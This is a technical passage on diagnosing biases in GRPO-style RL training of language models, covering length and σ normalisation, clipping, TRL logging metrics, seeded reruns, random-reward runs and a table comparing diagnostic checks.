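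The log should also cover every sampled response, including those that training discards. When Nohara and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce GFPO, responses at first seemed to be getting shorter than in the comparison run, but only because the code averaged the lengths after discarding the longest half.

To detect the effect of σ, the developer can divide a fixed set of prompts into easy, medium and hard by their pass rates before training, and plot each category's pass rate during the run. The developer can then compare the plot with one from a run without σ. The comparison is needed because any loss will raise pass rates faster on some prompts than on others, so unequal progress alone proves little.

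TRL logs the share of unanimous groups as `frac_reward_zero_std`. With right-or-wrong rewards, it should match the average of p^G + (1−p)^G over the prompts in the batch. Bay and Yearick tested this formula by drawing groups of eight from the 64 recorded attempts at each Big-Math problem. Of these groups, 43% were unanimous, against a predicted 44%.

A large mismatch can reveal a second reward. If the pass rates predict equal rewards in 44% of groups but the log shows 10%, then in about a third of all groups the responses are equally correct but differ in some other part of the reward, such as a brevity bonus. When the loss divides by σ, those groups train the model on the bonus alone, with as much weight as other groups. Logging both the share of groups with equal correctness and the share with equal total reward shows how common these groups are.

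TRL records how often ratios pass the lower and upper clipping limits. (`completions/clipped_ratio` is a separate metric for the share of responses cut off at the token limit.) The clipping figures should be zero when each round has only one update. When a round has more, it helps to record the ratios again after the last update. Ratios that have moved well past a limit could be a sign of the momentum effect that Fontana and colleagues derived, though updates to other tokens can also cause this.

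### Exact sums over a small problem

If a problem has only a few possible responses, the developer can compute the expected update without sampling noise. A program lists every possible group, runs the real loss code on each, multiplies each update by the group's probability, and adds the results. The total should be proportional to the gradient of the pass rate.

The earlier prompt has a correct response of 400 tokens with probability 0.10, and two wrong responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens with probability 0.45 each. Four samples from these responses can form 3⁴ = 81 ordered groups. The true gradient lowers the logits of the two wrong responses equally. If the loss divides by the group's total tokens but not by σ, the gradient summed over the 81 groups lowers the shorter wrong response's logit 1.8 times as much as the longer one's.

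The test problem should contain at least two prompts with different pass rates, because with a single prompt, dividing by σ changes only the size of the update. It should also contain two correct responses of different lengths, because accuracy can't reveal a preference between them.

Bay and Yearick's simulation is a larger version of the same idea. Its share of unanimous groups matched the formula very closely throughout training (R² = 0.999). Their formulas leave out clipping, KL penalties and graded rewards. An exact sum can include clipping and the optimiser if the program makes several updates on each group before averaging the changes, but this takes longer.

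### Reruns with one change

Only further training runs can show how much a bias matters for a particular model and dataset. Unlike the Dr. GRPO experiments, these runs should change the length divisor and the division by σ separately. In TRL, switching between `loss_type="grpo"` and `loss_type="dr_grpo"` changes only the token averaging, and `scale_rewards` controls the division by σ. Running all four combinations shows the effect of each setting and whether they interact.

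When comparing training runs, it is easy to change more than intended. Nohara and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with 512 prompts per round of sampling and 32 per update, which gives 16 updates per round. Responses became shorter and validation scores fell. With 64 prompts per round and 64 per update, which gives one update per round, responses became longer and scores stayed stable. They attribute the difference to repeated updates on old data, and the growing mismatch between the generating and training software in the first setting supports this. But the number of prompts per update also doubled. Runs with 512 prompts per round and 512 per update, or with 32 and 32, would help separate the two causes.

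Removing a divisor also changes the size of the gradient. AdamW cancels a constant factor, but many training programs cap the gradient's size before AdamW's update. A cap that rarely applied before the change may then apply to every batch. Logging the gradient's size before the cap is applied shows whether this has happened.

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, because with only one run of each, a harmless setting could appear to cause a failure. Nohara and colleagues had one run fail after a sudden jump in the mismatch between the two programs, but it finished normally when they restarted it with the same settings.

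The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the effect. If the scores of runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of √(2/n) points. With two runs per version, this is 1 point, so a true gain of 1 point can't be reliably distinguished from luck. With eight runs per version, it is 0.5 points. Differences in the length of wrong answers may be much larger than the noise, and then fewer runs are enough.

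Runs also learn at different speeds, and response length changes with accuracy, so it helps to compare lengths at the same pass rate as well as at the same step.

### Runs with random rewards

Replacing each reward with a fair coin toss isolates biases that don't depend on which responses are good. Every response then has an expected advantage of zero, with or without division by σ, and dividing by the response length |o| keeps it at zero. So neither division causes average drift in the first update on fresh samples.

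A consistent drift points to clipping or to repeated updates on the same responses. Repeated updates can cause a drift even without clipping. If one update raises a rewarded response's probability ratio to 1.1 and lowers a penalised one's to 0.9, the next update weights them by +1.1 and −0.9. The total is positive, so on average the update reinforces text the model happened to sample. Comparing runs with and without clipping, at the same number of updates per round, separates the two causes.

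The coin should be fair. With any other odds, the expected gradient is still zero, but only because rare, large gradients in one direction cancel frequent, small ones in the other. AdamW shrinks large gradients relative to small ones, so its updates may not cancel.

Over many steps, noise can also change average behaviour. If a token has a probability of 0.85 and its log-odds are equally likely to rise or fall by 1, the probability becomes 0.94 or 0.68, an average of 0.81. A single run may also improve by luck, so comparing clipped and unclipped runs requires several of each.

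The loss can still have a length bias even if neither kind of run drifts, because that bias depends on correct answers consistently getting positive advantages and wrong answers getting negative ones. When rewards are assigned by coin toss, a short answer gets larger updates than a long one, but those updates raise its probability as often as they lower it.

A better test for length bias uses real rewards on a task where the model can give the same correct answer briefly or with a full explanation. The developer starts with a model that does each about half the time and rewards only correctness, so both kinds of correct answer earn the same reward. If, across several seeds, brief answers become more common with the length divisor than with a constant divisor, the length divisor causes the difference. The constant divisor is needed for comparison because ordinary training also amplifies whichever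 correct answer is slightly more common at the start.

### Other reasons for growing length

Responses may become longer for reasons unrelated to the loss.

**Harder prompts.** Answers will get longer if the training set moves from easy to difficult problems. Discarding groups whose answers all receive the same reward has a similar effect once the model has mastered the easy prompts, because the remaining prompts are harder. Measuring length on a fixed set of prompts removes this effect from the comparison.

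**A token limit can hide growth in response length.** Suppose half the responses have 600 tokens and the other half would run to 1,800, but the program cuts them off at 1,000. The logged mean is 800. If the long responses grow to 3,000 tokens, the logged mean stays at 800, then jumps when the limit is raised. A response cut off before giving its answer also usually counts as wrong, so the limit itself creates a link between long responses and wrong ones.

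The limit on response length can be low; Mintlify lists TRL's default as 256 tokens. Nohara and colleagues chose a training limit of about 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of responses exceeded it at the start. When they doubled the limit in their tests from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of unfinished responses hardly changed, so a lack of room was not the main reason the models with the longest responses did worse.

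**Starting model and template.** A base model may continue the question instead of answering it, or answer and then keep writing. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when given only the question, and 0.0% with the template from DeepSeek-R1. Early in a run with that template, the model has to relearn how to present an answer, and this alone may change its response length. Runs used to compare losses should therefore share a starting checkpoint and a template.

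A reward model may score long answers higher, and some training recipes explicitly penalize length. With a plain right-or-wrong checker, every correct response in the log should have the same reward. If the rewards differ, something other than correctness is affecting them, and plotting them against length shows whether length is a factor.

The length divisor has a more specific effect, which is that it should make correct answers shorter and wrong ones longer than in a run with a constant divisor on the same prompts. Harder data or a reward that favors longer answers overall would change both lengths in the same direction. A length penalty that applies only to correct answers can also shorten them, which is another reason to inspect the reward first.

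### What each check can find

The checks complement one another, and the cheap ones can show which expensive ones are worth running.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Length divisor, σ, KL penalty, number of updates per round | How much each one affects this model |
| Token weights on saved responses | Preferences by length and by pass rate | Clipping and the optimiser; the group-total preference, if each prompt has only one group |
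| Gradient comparison on saved responses | Any systematic difference from the policy gradient at one checkpoint | Later updates, the optimiser, and small biases hidden by noise |
| Length of correct and wrong responses, per prompt | A growing gap between them | Whether the loss caused it |
| Pass rate of easy, medium and hard prompts | Uneven progress | Whether σ caused it, without a comparison run |
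| Share of unanimous groups, by correctness and by total reward | Wasted samples; groups that train only a secondary reward | Length bias |
| Clipping rates and final ratios | Active clipping; movement past the limits | Whether momentum or other tokens caused the movement |
| Exact sum over a small problem | Length, σ and small-group effects without noise | Interactions between prompts in a real model |
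| Rerun with one change and several seeds | The size of one effect in real training | Effects smaller than the variation between seeds |
| Random rewards, with and without clipping | Drift from clipping or repeated updates | Length bias and the weighting from σ |
| Real rewards with a deliberate tie | Preference between equally correct short and long answers | Whether that preference matters on the real task |
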